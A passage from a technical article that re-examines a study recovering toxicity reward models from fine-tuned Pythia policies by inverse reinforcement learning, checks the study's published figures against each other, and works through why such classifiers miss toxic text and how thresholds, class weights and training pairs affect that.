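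Suppose the only features are the number of insults and polite phrases per answer. The fine-tuned model averages 0.1 insults and 0.6 polite phrases, and the starting model averages 0.5 and 0.4, so the differences are −0.4 and +0.2. The largest gap in average score, about 0.45, comes from weights of −0.89 for insults and +0.45 for polite phrases. The estimated penalty for an insult is therefore twice the credit for a polite phrase. But the true reward may have given politeness no weight, if the model became more polite only as a side effect of dropping its insults.

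The full algorithm then trains a new policy on the estimated reward, adds it to the comparison and estimates the weights again. It repeats these steps until a new policy scores almost as well as the fine-tuned model.

Behaviour never determines a reward uniquely. Doubling every score, or adding 5 to every score, leaves the reward's preferences between answers unchanged, and a reward of zero for every text is compatible with any behaviour. This is a practical problem for a toxicity classifier because adding a constant changes which texts score below zero, and so changes the sensitivity. Joselowitz and colleagues saw this ambiguity among the 60 rewards they estimated, where eight for the smaller model performed about equally well with different weights. Some penalised toxic text more heavily, and others gave more credit to harmless text. Patel and colleagues, a team with some of the same members,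 later said that methods which treat all pairs of texts equally also have this problem.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews the work on language models that followed. Some newer papers use inverse reinforcement learning to build a reward from examples of good behaviour instead of auditing an existing model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for safety training, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does it for step-by-step reasoning.

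### From one classifier to four recovered rewards

The data were 2,000 English comments from Jigsaw's collection, 1,500 for training and 500 for testing, each set half toxic and half non-toxic. For fine-tuning, the team split each comment into a prompt (the opening) and a continuation.

The policies were two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models made for research. Both models are small, and the smaller one has fewer parameters than the model behind Perspective API. Both had already been through ordinary fine-tuning on Anthropic's dialogues about helpful and harmless answers.

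The team then fine-tuned both policies with PPO, using the negative of a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. The classifier was probably a RoBERTa model, judging by the name of the published 410M policy, *pythia-410m-roberta-lr_8e7-kl_01-steps_12000-rlhf-model*. Its model card, by jaredjoss, lists 12,000 training steps at a learning rate of 0.0000008. The team trained the 70M policy for 600 steps at nearly four times that learning rate, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model that was about a third as strong (0.035 against 0.1). These differences make the two sizes harder to compare.

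For each model size, the team used one fine-tuning run that succeeded and one that failed, meaning that the policy's toxicity scores hardly changed. They then tried to recover a reward from each of the four resulting policies. "Good" and "poor" in the recovered rewards' names describe the fine-tuning runs they came from.

Each recovered reward consists of the starting language model with its weights frozen and a single linear layer on top. The frozen model converts a text o into a list of numbers h(o), which serve as the features, and the linear layer converts these into a score:

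R(o) = w · h(o) + b

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, so the recovered reward can use only distinctions that the small frozen model already represents. Each training example pairs a non-toxic continuation from the fine-tuned model, labeled as preferred, with a toxic continuation of the same prompt from the starting model, labeled as rejected. Training does not use the original classifier's scores.

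### What the asymmetric loss penalises

Let x be the preferred (non-toxic) text's score minus the rejected text's score. The loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative. For example, the loss is −3 if the non-toxic text scores 3 points higher than the rejected text, and 6 if it scores 3 points lower.

With the ordinary pairwise loss, a pair has almost no effect on the weights once the preferred text scores well above the other. With this loss, a pair with a lead of 10 points affects the weights as much as the same pair would with a lead of 1. If every pair is in the right order, the loss pushes the weights towards the average difference between the features of the non-toxic and the toxic texts, as in the example with insults. Pairs in the wrong order count double in that average.

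Joselowitz and colleagues intended the double penalty to make the reward particularly sensitive to undesirable text, but it's doubtful that it does. The penalty applies whenever a pair is in the wrong order, whether the toxic text scored too high or the harmless one too low, so it penalises missed toxic text no more than a false alarm.

Like the ordinary pairwise loss, this one uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant b cancels out and training doesn't set the zero point.

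### Error rates on the test comments

The table gives the results on the 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic test comments. A score below zero counts as toxic. The paper reports sensitivity and specificity, and the counts, Youden's J and accuracy are calculated from them.

| Recovered reward | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
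| 70M good | 125 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 50.0% | 99.2% | 0.49 | 74.6% |
| 410M good | 238 of 250 | 65 of 250 | 95.2% | 74.0% | 0.69 | 84.6% |
| 70M poor | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 410M poor | 46 of 250 | 6 of 250 | 18.4% | 97.6% | 0.16 | 58.0% |

The smaller of the two good reward models misses half the toxic comments and almost never flags a harmless one, while the larger misses 12 toxic comments and flags 65 harmless ones. Sampling error can't explain the difference in sensitivity, since the margins of error are about 6 and 3 points.

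One comment in the paper shows both kinds of error. In it, a Wikipedia editor tells another to stop changing a page and ends with "you prick". The good 70M reward gave the comment 1.37, which counts as non-toxic, and the good 410M reward gave it −8.74. After the team deleted the insult, the 70M score hardly moved, to 1.39. The 410M score rose to −2.27, so the larger reward still flagged a plain request to stop editing.

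The team also rewrote two harmless comments to fill them with insults. The good 70M reward's scores fell from 15.87 to 1.77 and from 11.50 to 0.77, and the good 410M reward gave the rewrites −9.58 and −18.43. Joselowitz and colleagues write that adding toxic words leads to negative rewards at both sizes, but the two 70M scores are still positive. The 70M reward would therefore have classified both rewrites as non-toxic, although raising the threshold from 0 to 2 would have flagged them.

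Many of the other errors also had scores close to the threshold. The good 70M reward's misses cluster near zero, and the good 410M reward's false alarms are most common just below it. A modest change in threshold could therefore have changed both models' error rates considerably.

The table is weak evidence that larger reward models catch more toxicity, because it contains only one recovered reward for each combination of size and fine-tuning. The eight similar 70M rewards differed in how strictly they treated toxic text, so choosing a different one might have changed the balance of errors.

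Overfitting does not explain the errors. On the training comments, the good 410M reward had a sensitivity of 93.1% and a specificity of 73.2% (calculated from the published counts), close to its test results. The poor 410M reward flagged 16.4% of the toxic training comments, about the same share as in the test.

Joselowitz and colleagues also added random noise to the rewards, but robustness to noise turned out to be a bad guide to quality. The good 70M reward got worse once the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. The good 410M reward held steady, but so did both poor rewards, because their scores were so large that the noise made no difference. A reward that labels everything non-toxic can therefore be very robust to noise.

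### Checking the published figures against each other

The paper's main text gives accuracies of 84.15% for the good 70M reward and 88.52% for the good 410M reward, both higher than in the table above. Neither figure can come from a single test on 500 comments, because accuracy on such a test must be a multiple of 0.2%. The figures could be averages over several runs, or come from different versions of the rewards.

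The gap for the 70M reward is too large to come from rounding. A model that misses half the toxic comments on a balanced test can't have an accuracy above 75%, even if it never flags a harmless one, so an accuracy of 84.15% and a sensitivity of 50% can't belong to the same model on this test set. The main text also gives the 70M reward an F1 of 82.36%, but the model's error rates imply an F1 of 66% if toxic is the positive class and 80% if non-toxic is.

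The larger reward's figures are more consistent with each other. Its printed F1 of 86.19% is close to the 86.1% that follows from its error rates, and the abstract's claim of "up to 85%" accuracy matches the 84.6% in the table. The error rates in the table are safer to use, since each corresponds to a whole number of comments out of 250. Someone who read only the main text would think the good 70M reward was fairly accurate and would have no reason to suspect that it missed half of the toxic comments.

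The poor 70M reward never flagged anything, so it agreed with the original classifier only on comments that the original also left unflagged. The two agreed on 321 of the 500 test comments (64.2%), which means the original flagged the other 179. It therefore caught at most 179 of the 250 toxic comments, or about 72%.

The results for the good 410M reward narrow this down. It agreed with the original classifier on 72.0% of the test comments. On another 14.6% the reward was right and the classifier was wrong, and on the remaining 13.4% the classifier was right and the reward was wrong. The reward's accuracy was 84.6%, so the classifier's was 84.6 − 14.6 + 13.4 = 83.4%, or 417 correct labels. With 179 flags, the classifier could have reached that total only if 173 flags were right and 6 were wrong. Its sensitivity was therefore 69.2% and its specificity 97.6%.

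These two figures are accurate only if the printed agreement rates are, and at least one of those rates looks wrong. On the training comments, the published counts for the good 410M reward imply that it agreed with the classifier 70.9% of the time, but the printed rate is 73.3%. The upper limit of 72% on the classifier's sensitivity doesn't depend on the 410M figures.

The classifier that served as the "ground truth" reward missed around three in ten toxic comments. Joselowitz and colleagues say that both good rewards were more accurate than the classifier. But by the error rates in the table, the 70M reward was about 9 percentage points less accurate. The 410M reward classified six more comments correctly out of 500, which is too few to show a real difference.

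Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the recovered reward copied the original, since two unrelated classifiers that both detect toxicity would often agree. If the good 410M reward and the original classifier made their errors independently, they would agree on 67% of the toxic comments and 73% of the harmless ones, or 70% overall. They actually agreed on 72%. For the good 70M reward, the same calculation gives 73%, and the published figures imply an actual agreement of about 75%.

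The method seems to have found a fairly general sense of toxicity in the frozen model's features, and little that was specific to the classifier used to train the policy. The scores may match more closely than the labels do. Still, an auditor could not use rewards like these to learn which kinds of abuse the original reward had missed.

### Fine-tuning on the recovered rewards

The team then fine-tuned the starting models again, using the recovered rewards in place of the original classifier. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs on the Jigsaw comments and the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts. Figures after the ± sign give the spread over 15 random seeds.

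| Policy | 70M, Jigsaw | 70M, RealToxicityPrompts | 410M, Jigsaw | 410M, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.59% | 12.38% | 6.77% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the original classifier | 4.19 ± 0.35% | 6.71 ± 0.37% | 6.08 ± 0.56% | 22.16 ± 1.16% |
| Trained on the good recovered reward | 4.05 ± 0.53% | 6.15 ± 1.02% | 6.11 ± 0.51% | 22.29 ± 0.55% |
| Trained on the poor recovered reward | 8.83 ± 2.11% | 16.51 ± 3.24% | 6.61 ± 1.19% | 23.60 ± 0.46% |

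The clearest result is that fine-tuning with the poor 70M reward model made the language model more toxic than it was before. The toxic share rose from 5.6% to 8.8% on the Jigsaw comments and by a third on RealToxicityPrompts.

A reward model that labels every text non-toxic can still change a policy unless it also gives every text the same score, because PPO uses the scores and ignores the labels. This model's scores were all far above zero, but they varied from text to text. Joselowitz and colleagues compare the effect of the poor reward models to training with random feedback. Random feedback would explain why the results varied so much between seeds, but it explains less well why toxicity rose on average. That rise could also happen if the reward model tended to give toxic text slightly higher scores.

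The good 70M reward worked about as well as the original classifier. Joselowitz and colleagues call its result a significant improvement, but on the Jigsaw comments the difference is 0.14 percentage points, well within the spread between seeds. On RealToxicityPrompts the good reward is ahead by 0.56 points, which is suggestive at most.

At a threshold of zero, the good 70M reward caught 50% of the toxic test comments and the original classifier caught about 69%, yet the two surprisingly produced almost equally clean policies. A reward can label many toxic texts non-toxic and still train a policy well, as long as it scores those texts lower than harmless ones. For example, the insults lowered the score of each rewritten comment by more than 10 points without taking it below zero.

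Training changed toxicity much less at 410M. The good reward has the highest J of the four, but training on it lowered the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts only from 23.65% to 22.29%. Training on the original classifier gave almost the same result, 22.16%, so the recovered reward was probably not what limited the improvement. The stronger penalty for drift and the lower learning rate may have kept the 410M policy close to its starting point, or a larger model may be harder to change. These explanations can't be separated because the model's size and the training settings changed together.

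The poor 410M reward, which flagged 18.4% of the toxic comments, barely changed the policy. That is a milder outcome than at 70M, but it may only be because no reward could change this policy much under these settings. The difference therefore doesn't show that a sensitivity of 18% is harmless and a sensitivity of 0% is harmful.

The paper's phrase "evaluation spans across 15 seeds" could mean 15 separate training runs or 15 rounds of sampling from one trained model. In the second case, the spread in the table leaves out the differences between training runs and makes the averages look more certain than they are. The rise in toxicity with the poor 70M reward is large enough to be credible for the model that was trained, but a second training run might give a rather different number.

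The study covers only two model sizes, one task and English comments. The guard models that developers now consider using as reward models are larger, and nobody can extrapolate their error rates from those of a 70M and a 410M model. The test comments also came from people, not from the policies being trained.

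## Finding out why a classifier rarely flags anything

Five causes can make a classifier flag almost nothing, and they are worth testing in roughly this order, easiest first. The tests start from the classifier's raw scores on a few hundred labelled texts, at least a hundred of them toxic. As in the four reward models that Joselowitz and colleagues tested, a high score here means non-toxic, and a text counts as toxic when its score is below the threshold.

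### A misplaced zero

Developers often put a reward model's threshold at zero, although training on pairs doesn't set a zero point. In the study's reward models, R(o) = w · h(o) + b, the constant b is only part of what cancels. Let m be the average of the features h(o) over all texts, and u(o) the amount by which one text's features differ from that average. Then

R(o) = w · u(o) + (w · m + b)

The part in brackets is the same for every text, so it is an offset that cancels when the loss subtracts one score from another. A pair that scores 2 and −1 has the same loss as a pair that scores 402 and 399, and both change the weights by the same amount. But with a threshold of zero, the classifier flags the toxic text that scores −1 and misses the one that scores 399.

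The usual pairwise loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Because the probabilities depend only on differences, they don't fix the level of the scores, so statisticians impose an extra condition. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that the level is also unfixed in reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, and fixes it by labelling individual answers according to whether they meet a set standard.

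The offset can differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that the two answers in a pair share a prompt, so adding a separate constant for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose the harmless and toxic answers to one prompt score 12 and 8, and those to another score 3 and −1. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the toxic answers from the harmless ones. If accuracy on pairs from the same prompt is high but AUC across all prompts is much lower, the offsets probably vary.

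A threshold sweep shows how much the position of zero matters. For the good 70M reward, the study gives means of 11.06 and 1.07 and standard deviations of 5.78 and 4.89. It introduces the toxic figures first, but its discussion of the good rewards makes sense only if the higher mean belongs to the harmless comments. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, a threshold t gives

sensitivity = Φ((t − 1.07) / 4.89)
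specificity = Φ((11.06 − t) / 5.78)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table shows the results (arithmetic).

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 99% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 41% | 97% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 58% | 94% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 73% | 89% | 0.61 |
| 5.6 | 82% | 83% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 92% | 70% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 97% | 57% | 0.54 |

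The normal approximation is rough. At a threshold of zero, it predicts a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 97%, while the actual values were 50% and 99.2%. But this error is small compared with the effect of moving the threshold from 0 to 5.6, which doubles the sensitivity without changing the weights.

The good 410M reward errs the other way, flagging too many harmless comments. Its mean scores are 7.10 for harmless comments and −18.63 for toxic ones, with standard deviations near 9.6, so a threshold of zero is too close to the harmless scores. Moving the threshold to −5.8 would give about 91% for both sensitivity and specificity, instead of the measured 95.2% and 74.0%. The two good rewards made opposite errors largely because of where zero fell relative to their scores.

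Making the scores sum to zero would have worked well here, but only because the test set was balanced. It would put the good 70M reward's threshold at 6.1, almost exactly where J peaks. On text that is 10% toxic, the same rule would put the threshold at 10.1, and the classifier would flag over 40% of harmless texts.

Zero is a meaningless threshold for the poor 70M reward, which flagged none of the 500 test comments. Its two means are 406.15 and 407.34, with deviations of 1.03 and 0.94. The loss gives b no gradient, so b stays at its initial value, and nearly all of the 400 points must come from w · m.

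Whether this reward ranks comments correctly depends on which mean belongs to the toxic ones. In the order that the study states, toxic comments average 406.15, and

AUC = Φ(1.19 / √(1.03² + 0.94²)) = Φ(0.85) = 0.80

A threshold of 406.8 would then catch about 74% of the toxic comments and leave 72% of the harmless ones unflagged. But the stated order is wrong for the good rewards. If it is wrong here too, the AUC is 0.20, which means the model usually gives a toxic comment a higher score than a harmless one.

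The evidence is mixed on whether the classifier's ranking is reversed. The study's appendix describes the toxic comments as closer to the decision boundary than the harmless ones, which fits an AUC of 0.80. But fine-tuning with this reward made the policy more toxic, as a reversed ranking would. Reversed rankings seem to have occurred elsewhere in this project. An earlier version of the study reports that accuracy at 70M varied between runs from below 30% to above 80%. On a balanced set, a misplaced threshold can lower accuracy to 50%, but accuracy of 30% requires a classifier that flags harmless comments more often than toxic ones. An AUC of 0.80 is still slightly more likely, because the appendix describes this particular model's scores.

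The study's examples of edited comments don't settle the question. Their scores for this reward are about 422 to 429, more than 15 points above both means. Two unrelated pairs of comments also have the same two scores, 427.09 and 428.71. At least one set of figures must come from another version of the model or from a copying error.

On either reading, the scores contain information about toxicity that is completely absent from the labels. Storing the scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model training, would erase most of the difference between the means, because the format can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512.

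An AUC well above 0.5 with nearly all scores on one side of the threshold is the sign of a misplaced zero. An AUC well below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, and the tester should first check for swapped labels or a missing minus sign. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) compares every good sample with every bad one, as AUC does, to learn from a reward with an unknown offset.

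The poor 410M reward fails this test differently. According to the appendix, its scores cluster near 200 and −200. Any threshold between the two clusters gives almost the same labels, so moving the threshold slightly from zero would not have raised the sensitivity of 18.4%. Raising the threshold into the upper cluster would help only if the scores there also rank comments by toxicity, and the published figures don't show whether they do.

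### Rare toxic examples and weak features

Some classifiers have a sensible threshold and still label nearly every text non-toxic, because doing so gives the highest accuracy when toxic texts are rare and the evidence of toxicity is weak.

Suppose harmless texts have normally distributed scores with mean d, toxic texts have mean 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. So d measures how far apart the classifier puts the two groups. Let π be the share of texts that are toxic. A text with score s is more likely to be toxic than harmless when

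π · e^(−s²/2) > (1 − π) · e^(−(s − d)²/2)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the threshold that maximises accuracy:

s < d/2 − ln((1 − π)/π) / d

Toxic scores have mean 0 and deviation 1, so the share of them below this threshold is

sensitivity = Φ( d/2 − ln((1 − π)/π) / d )

| Toxic share | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 84% | 93% |
| 10% | 4% | 46% | 78% |
| 5% | 1% | 32% | 70% |
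| 1% | 0% | 10% | 49% |

With 10% of texts toxic and d = 1, the most accurate classifier catches 4% of the toxic texts and is right about 90.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for calling everything non-toxic. A threshold halfway between the two groups would catch 69% of the toxic texts, but accuracy would drop to 69% because the classifier would also flag 31% of the harmless ones.

Developers rarely train on accuracy directly, but they usually end up with the same decision rule as if they had. A classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss on individually labelled texts learns to estimate the probability that a text is toxic. If those estimates are correct, a probability threshold of 0.5 is the accuracy-maximizing threshold derived above.

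Detoxify appears to behave this way. If scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, any published pair of error rates gives d, which equals Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Yue's error rates for Detoxify give a d of about 1.9 at both thresholds. With 7.6% of the comments toxic, the formula for sensitivity predicts about 35%, which is what Yue measured at the 0.6 threshold. If Detoxify's training data had a similar share of toxic comments, that share is enough to explain its low sensitivity.

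In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) measured d directly for newer reward models. They call it Cohen's d, the usual name for a difference in means divided by the standard deviation. They recovered rewards from detoxified language models, much as Joselowitz and colleagues did, and found a d of 1.325 with Llama-3.2-1B and 1.821 with Llama-3.1-8B. The normal model predicts AUCs of 0.83 and 0.90 from these values, close to the measured 0.832 and 0.916. If 10% of texts were toxic, the accuracy-maximising threshold would give the smaller model a sensitivity of 16% and the larger one 38%.

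The signs of this cause are a small toxic share in the training data, a modest AUC, and probabilities that are about right, so that roughly 20% of the texts given a 20% chance of being toxic are toxic. Bou and colleagues observed that smaller models can be "calibrated but uninformative", meaning their probabilities are reliable but rank texts poorly. A new threshold fixes most of the problem if the cause is a misplaced zero, but if the features are weak, it raises sensitivity only by adding many false alarms. At d = 1, no threshold gives a J above 0.38.

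This cause can't explain the reward models in the study by Joselowitz and colleagues. Half of their data were toxic, so the logarithm is zero and the formula gives a sensitivity of at least 50% for any positive d. The poor reward models had sensitivities of 0% and 18.4%. A pairwise loss also doesn't use the proportion of toxic texts, because each pair contributes one preferred and one rejected text.

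The mix of examples can still matter with pairs. In a small demonstration with single adjectives, adding redundant non-toxic examples could make the recovered reward worse, while a modest number of extra toxic examples sharply improved its precision.

### Training pairs with too little contrast

A reward model trained on pairs learns only from what differs within each pair. Patel and colleagues write this as a condition on the weights θ:

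θ · (h(o⁺) − h(o⁻)) ≥ 0

Here o⁺ is the preferred text and o⁻ the rejected one. If the two texts have nearly the same features, the difference is close to zero and almost any weights satisfy the condition. If the texts differ only in length, the model learns to prefer longer or shorter texts and learns nothing about abuse.

Joselowitz and colleagues blame this for their poor rewards. They compared the toxicity of the language models' outputs before and after the failed fine-tuning runs, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely. Most samples, especially those scoring near 0 or 1, kept nearly the same toxicity score, so the "non-toxic" text in a typical pair was about as toxic as the "toxic" text.

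Even a successful run may produce little contrast. In the study, fine-tuning on the original classifier reduced the toxic share of the 70M policy's output on the Jigsaw comments from 5.6% to 4.2%. If someone randomly paired 1,000 outputs from before training with 1,000 from after it, only the earlier output would be toxic in about 54 pairs, and only the later one in about 40. Nearly all of the other 900 or so pairs would contain two harmless texts. The net evidence against toxicity would be a difference of about 14 pairs in 1,000. Patel and colleagues left out the least toxic prompts to make sure the signal was strong enough.

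The adjective demonstration shows the opposite extreme. The team trained a small model to complete sentences with an adjective, and 151 of its 500 adjectives were on a list of toxic ones. After they fine-tuned it with a reward of about 0.5 for a non-toxic adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one, none of its 500 adjectives were toxic. From 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic sentences, the method recovered a reward with a recall (sensitivity) of 0.92 and a precision of 0.73, presumably with toxic as the positive class. But sorting adjectives from two lists is much easier than judging comments, so this isn't a fair measure of how much contrast alone contributes.

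The arbitrary offset determined which label the poor 70M reward gave every comment. With uninformative pairs, the offset could just as easily have been −407, and the model would have flagged all 500 comments. The team attributes the extreme lean towards "non-toxic" to the pairs' low contrast, which seems to confuse two faults. Low contrast probably made the ranking worse, but it doesn't explain why every comment was labelled non-toxic. If the AUC was in fact 0.80, the ranking wasn't that bad.

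A developer can test for low contrast before training by having people, or a classifier from a different family, score both texts in a few hundred pairs, then plotting the differences. If most are close to zero, the pairs need replacing. After training, another sign of low contrast is that the reward model orders new pairs correctly only slightly more than half the time. The developer can also check by retraining with a different random seed, because weak data allow two runs to end with very different weights.

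### Too little capacity, or frozen features

Sometimes the data are fine but the model can't use them. A linear layer on frozen features only computes a weighted sum of those features. For example, calling someone "clever" is praise after a good answer but contempt after a stupid mistake, and the layer can separate the two uses only if some feature already combines the word with its context. Bou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which also uses frozen features, and note that weak representations can hide the structure of a task.

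Poor training of the linear layer can look exactly like poor features. Suppose harmless and toxic texts differ by 2 on a feature for politeness, which has a standard deviation of 1, and by 3 on a feature for length, which has a standard deviation of 6. The two features are otherwise unrelated. Politeness separates the groups well and length hardly at all. The best weights rely almost entirely on politeness and give

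d = √((2/1)² + (3/6)²) = 2.06

which corresponds to an AUC of 0.93. Now suppose that training makes the weights proportional to the raw differences, 2 and 3. The means are then 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13 apart, but the deviation of the scores is √(2² × 1² + 3² × 6²) = 18.1. This gives a d of 0.72 and an AUC of 0.69, from the same features.

Joselowitz and colleagues' asymmetric loss pushes the weights in this direction once most pairs are in the right order, so some of the weakness of their rewards may come from the loss. Bou and colleagues avoid much of the problem by standardising the features (dividing each by its standard deviation) before training. In the example, this brings d back to 2.06.

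Testing for this cause requires some retraining. The test that takes the least compute is to fit an ordinary logistic regression to the same frozen features, using human-labelled texts, and measure its AUC on other labelled texts. If the AUC is well above the original classifier's, the features were good enough and the original training failed to make good use of them. If it isn't, the developer can unfreeze the model and fine-tune all its weights on the same labels. If that raises the AUC, the frozen features were limiting performance. The developer has good reason to suspect that the model is too small only if full fine-tuning also fails, and even then the labels may be at fault.

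### Text unlike the training data

The clearest sign of this cause is that sensitivity is acceptable on held-out text from the training source but much lower on labelled answers from the policy. A misplaced zero would lower sensitivity on both.

A small reward model's scores can change a lot when only the wording changes. When Joselowitz and colleagues paraphrased a polite comment about deleting a Wikipedia article, the original classifier's score barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28. The good 70M reward's score fell from 14.29 to 6.62, and the good 410M reward's from 18.28 to 7.75. The comment stayed on the harmless side both times, but with a threshold of 5.6 for the 70M reward, the paraphrase would have been only about one point above the cutoff.

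A shift in the other direction causes missed abuse. If the policy's style raised all of the good 70M reward's scores by 3 points, the same normal approximation gives a sensitivity of about 62% instead of 82% at a threshold of 5.6, while specificity would rise from 83% to 93%. AUC within the policy's answers would not change, so the developer could correct the shift with a new threshold. If AUC also drops, the classifier doesn't recognise the new kind of abuse, and no threshold will help much.

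Bou and colleagues use the reward model's uncertainty to find unfamiliar text. Their method estimates a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, so each text gets a range of scores. The variance of these scores correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.989) with the text's distance from the training data. In a linear model, however, the variance of the score is a weighted sum of the squared features. The features were centred on the training data, so texts far from the centre get a high variance almost automatically. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the scores for those texts are wrong.

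Their other test is more convincing. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and compared how well different signals identified the affected outputs. The variance had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity probability from a RoBERTa classifier had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.58. Uncertainty is therefore useful for choosing which answers to label first. Low variance does not guarantee that the classifier is right, though, because a text can use familiar words to express a kind of contempt that was never labeled toxic in the training data.

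### Model size and training quality

Bou and colleagues provide the best evidence that model size matters. They chose the toxicity threshold on validation data, so a badly placed threshold can't account for their results. Going from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B raised AUC from 0.832 to 0.916 and F1 from 0.751 to 0.847. On a different task, predicting which answers a helpfulness model would prefer, the same change left AUC at 0.70 and raised F1 only from 0.630 to 0.645. A larger model seems to help when its features represent the task better, which size alone doesn't guarantee.

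The comparison has other weaknesses. The two Llama models come from different releases, and a classifier supplied the reference labels for toxicity. The language models also generated the texts that the rewards scored, so the larger model may have produced clearer examples.

The results at 70M and 410M are weaker evidence that model size helps than they appear to be. At a threshold of zero, the good rewards' sensitivities were far apart, but recovering d from the full error rates gives nearly equal values, 2.4 for the 70M reward and 2.3 for the 410M reward. The published means and deviations give 1.9 and 2.7, which favours the larger model. The two calculations differ because the scores aren't normally distributed and because the 70M reward's specificity is based on only two false alarms. In the earlier version of the study, the smaller model's best reward was slightly more accurate, at 80.4%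 against 78.2%. The larger model may therefore rank comments better, but most of the gap in sensitivity comes from the offset.

Training quality made a bigger difference in the same study. The good and poor 410M rewards had the same architecture and frozen features, but their error rates give a d of 2.3 for the good reward and 1.1 for the poor one. At 70M, the means and deviations give 1.9 for the good reward and either 1.2 or −1.2 for the poor one. The study has only one reward of each kind at each size, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Bou and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they kept Llama-3.2-1B and changed only the procedure, training in five successive rounds instead of one. AUC rose from 0.795 to 0.832, slightly less than half the gain from moving to the 8B model.

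The kind of text can matter more than both. The good 70M reward's means and standard deviations imply an AUC of about 0.91 on Jigsaw comments, while a model more than ten times as large reached only 0.832 on short machine-written continuations. In Yue's comparison, s-nlp's RoBERTa classifier had a J of 0.74, against 0.38 for the much larger Qwen2.5-7B, partly because it was trained on labels from the same source as the test labels. A developer whose small classifier flags almost nothing should therefore check the threshold, the training pairs and the match between training and test text before trying a larger model.

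## Correcting a classifier that misses toxic text

Moving a threshold takes minutes, while collecting new training pairs can take weeks, so it makes sense to try the quicker remedies first, provided they fit the cause. A new threshold completely fixes a misplaced zero point in the classifier's scores, but it doesn't help if the features don't distinguish contempt from praise.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

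Before choosing a threshold, a developer has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss costs C_miss, a false alarm costs C_false and a share π of the texts is toxic, the average cost per text is

cost = π · (1 − sensitivity) · C_miss + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity) · C_false

The table uses the good 70M reward from Joselowitz and colleagues, which missed half the toxic comments with its threshold at zero. The figures are calculated for 1,000 answers, 100 of them toxic, assuming normally distributed scores with the published means and standard deviations. Each false alarm carries a penalty of 1.

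| Threshold | Toxic answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 25 | 320 | 1,205 |
| 4.4 | 25 | 112 | 237 | 612 |
| 6.1 | 15 | 176 | 251 | 476 |
| 8.3 | 7 | 285 | 320 | 425 |

If a miss has a weight of 5, the best threshold is about 4.4. Raising the threshold from zero to that value catches 34 more toxic answers but flags 87 more harmless ones, so specificity drops from 97% to 88%. If a miss has a weight of 20, the best threshold is about 8.3, and the classifier flags almost a third of the harmless answers. With a weight of 5, any threshold between 3.5 and 5.5 keeps the total weighted error within 3% of the minimum, so the exact value isn't critical.

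Youden's J peaks at a threshold of about 6.1. Choosing the threshold that maximises J implicitly treats a miss as (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, where π is the share of answers that are toxic. This ratio is 9 when 10% of answers are toxic and 99 when 1% are, and few developers who maximise J on a balanced test set would defend a ratio of 99.

There is a shortcut for classifiers whose probabilities are reliable. If a text has probability p of being toxic, leaving it unflagged costs p · C_miss on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) · C_false. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

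p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the two errors are weighted 1 and 5, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. The usual 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad. But the lower threshold requires probabilities that are accurate near 0.17, and those from small models may not be. Bou and colleagues converted their recovered rewards' scores to probabilities and found an average gap between predicted and observed frequencies of 9.4 percentage points for Llama-3.2-1B and 5.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. A gap of 9 points is large relative to a threshold of 17%, so it is safer to add up the weighted errors on labelled answers, as in the table.

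Changing the threshold does not change how the classifier ranks texts, so any gain in sensitivity lowers specificity. The other remedies require more resources and are worthwhile mainly when changing the threshold would sacrifice too much specificity for the sensitivity gained.

### Making up for rare toxic examples

If a classifier learned from text that was 5% toxic, its developer can correct for the imbalance with class weights, resampling or logit adjustment. Class weights make errors on toxic texts count more during training. With y equal to 1 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text, and p the predicted probability of "toxic", the weighted loss is

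loss = −w · y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

When 5% of texts are toxic, giving each toxic text a weight w of 19 makes the two classes equally influential in training. An ideal classifier trained this way predicts odds of toxicity 19 times the true odds. For a text with a true 10% chance of being toxic, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 19 to 9, a probability of 68%, so the classifier now flags it at a threshold of 0.5.

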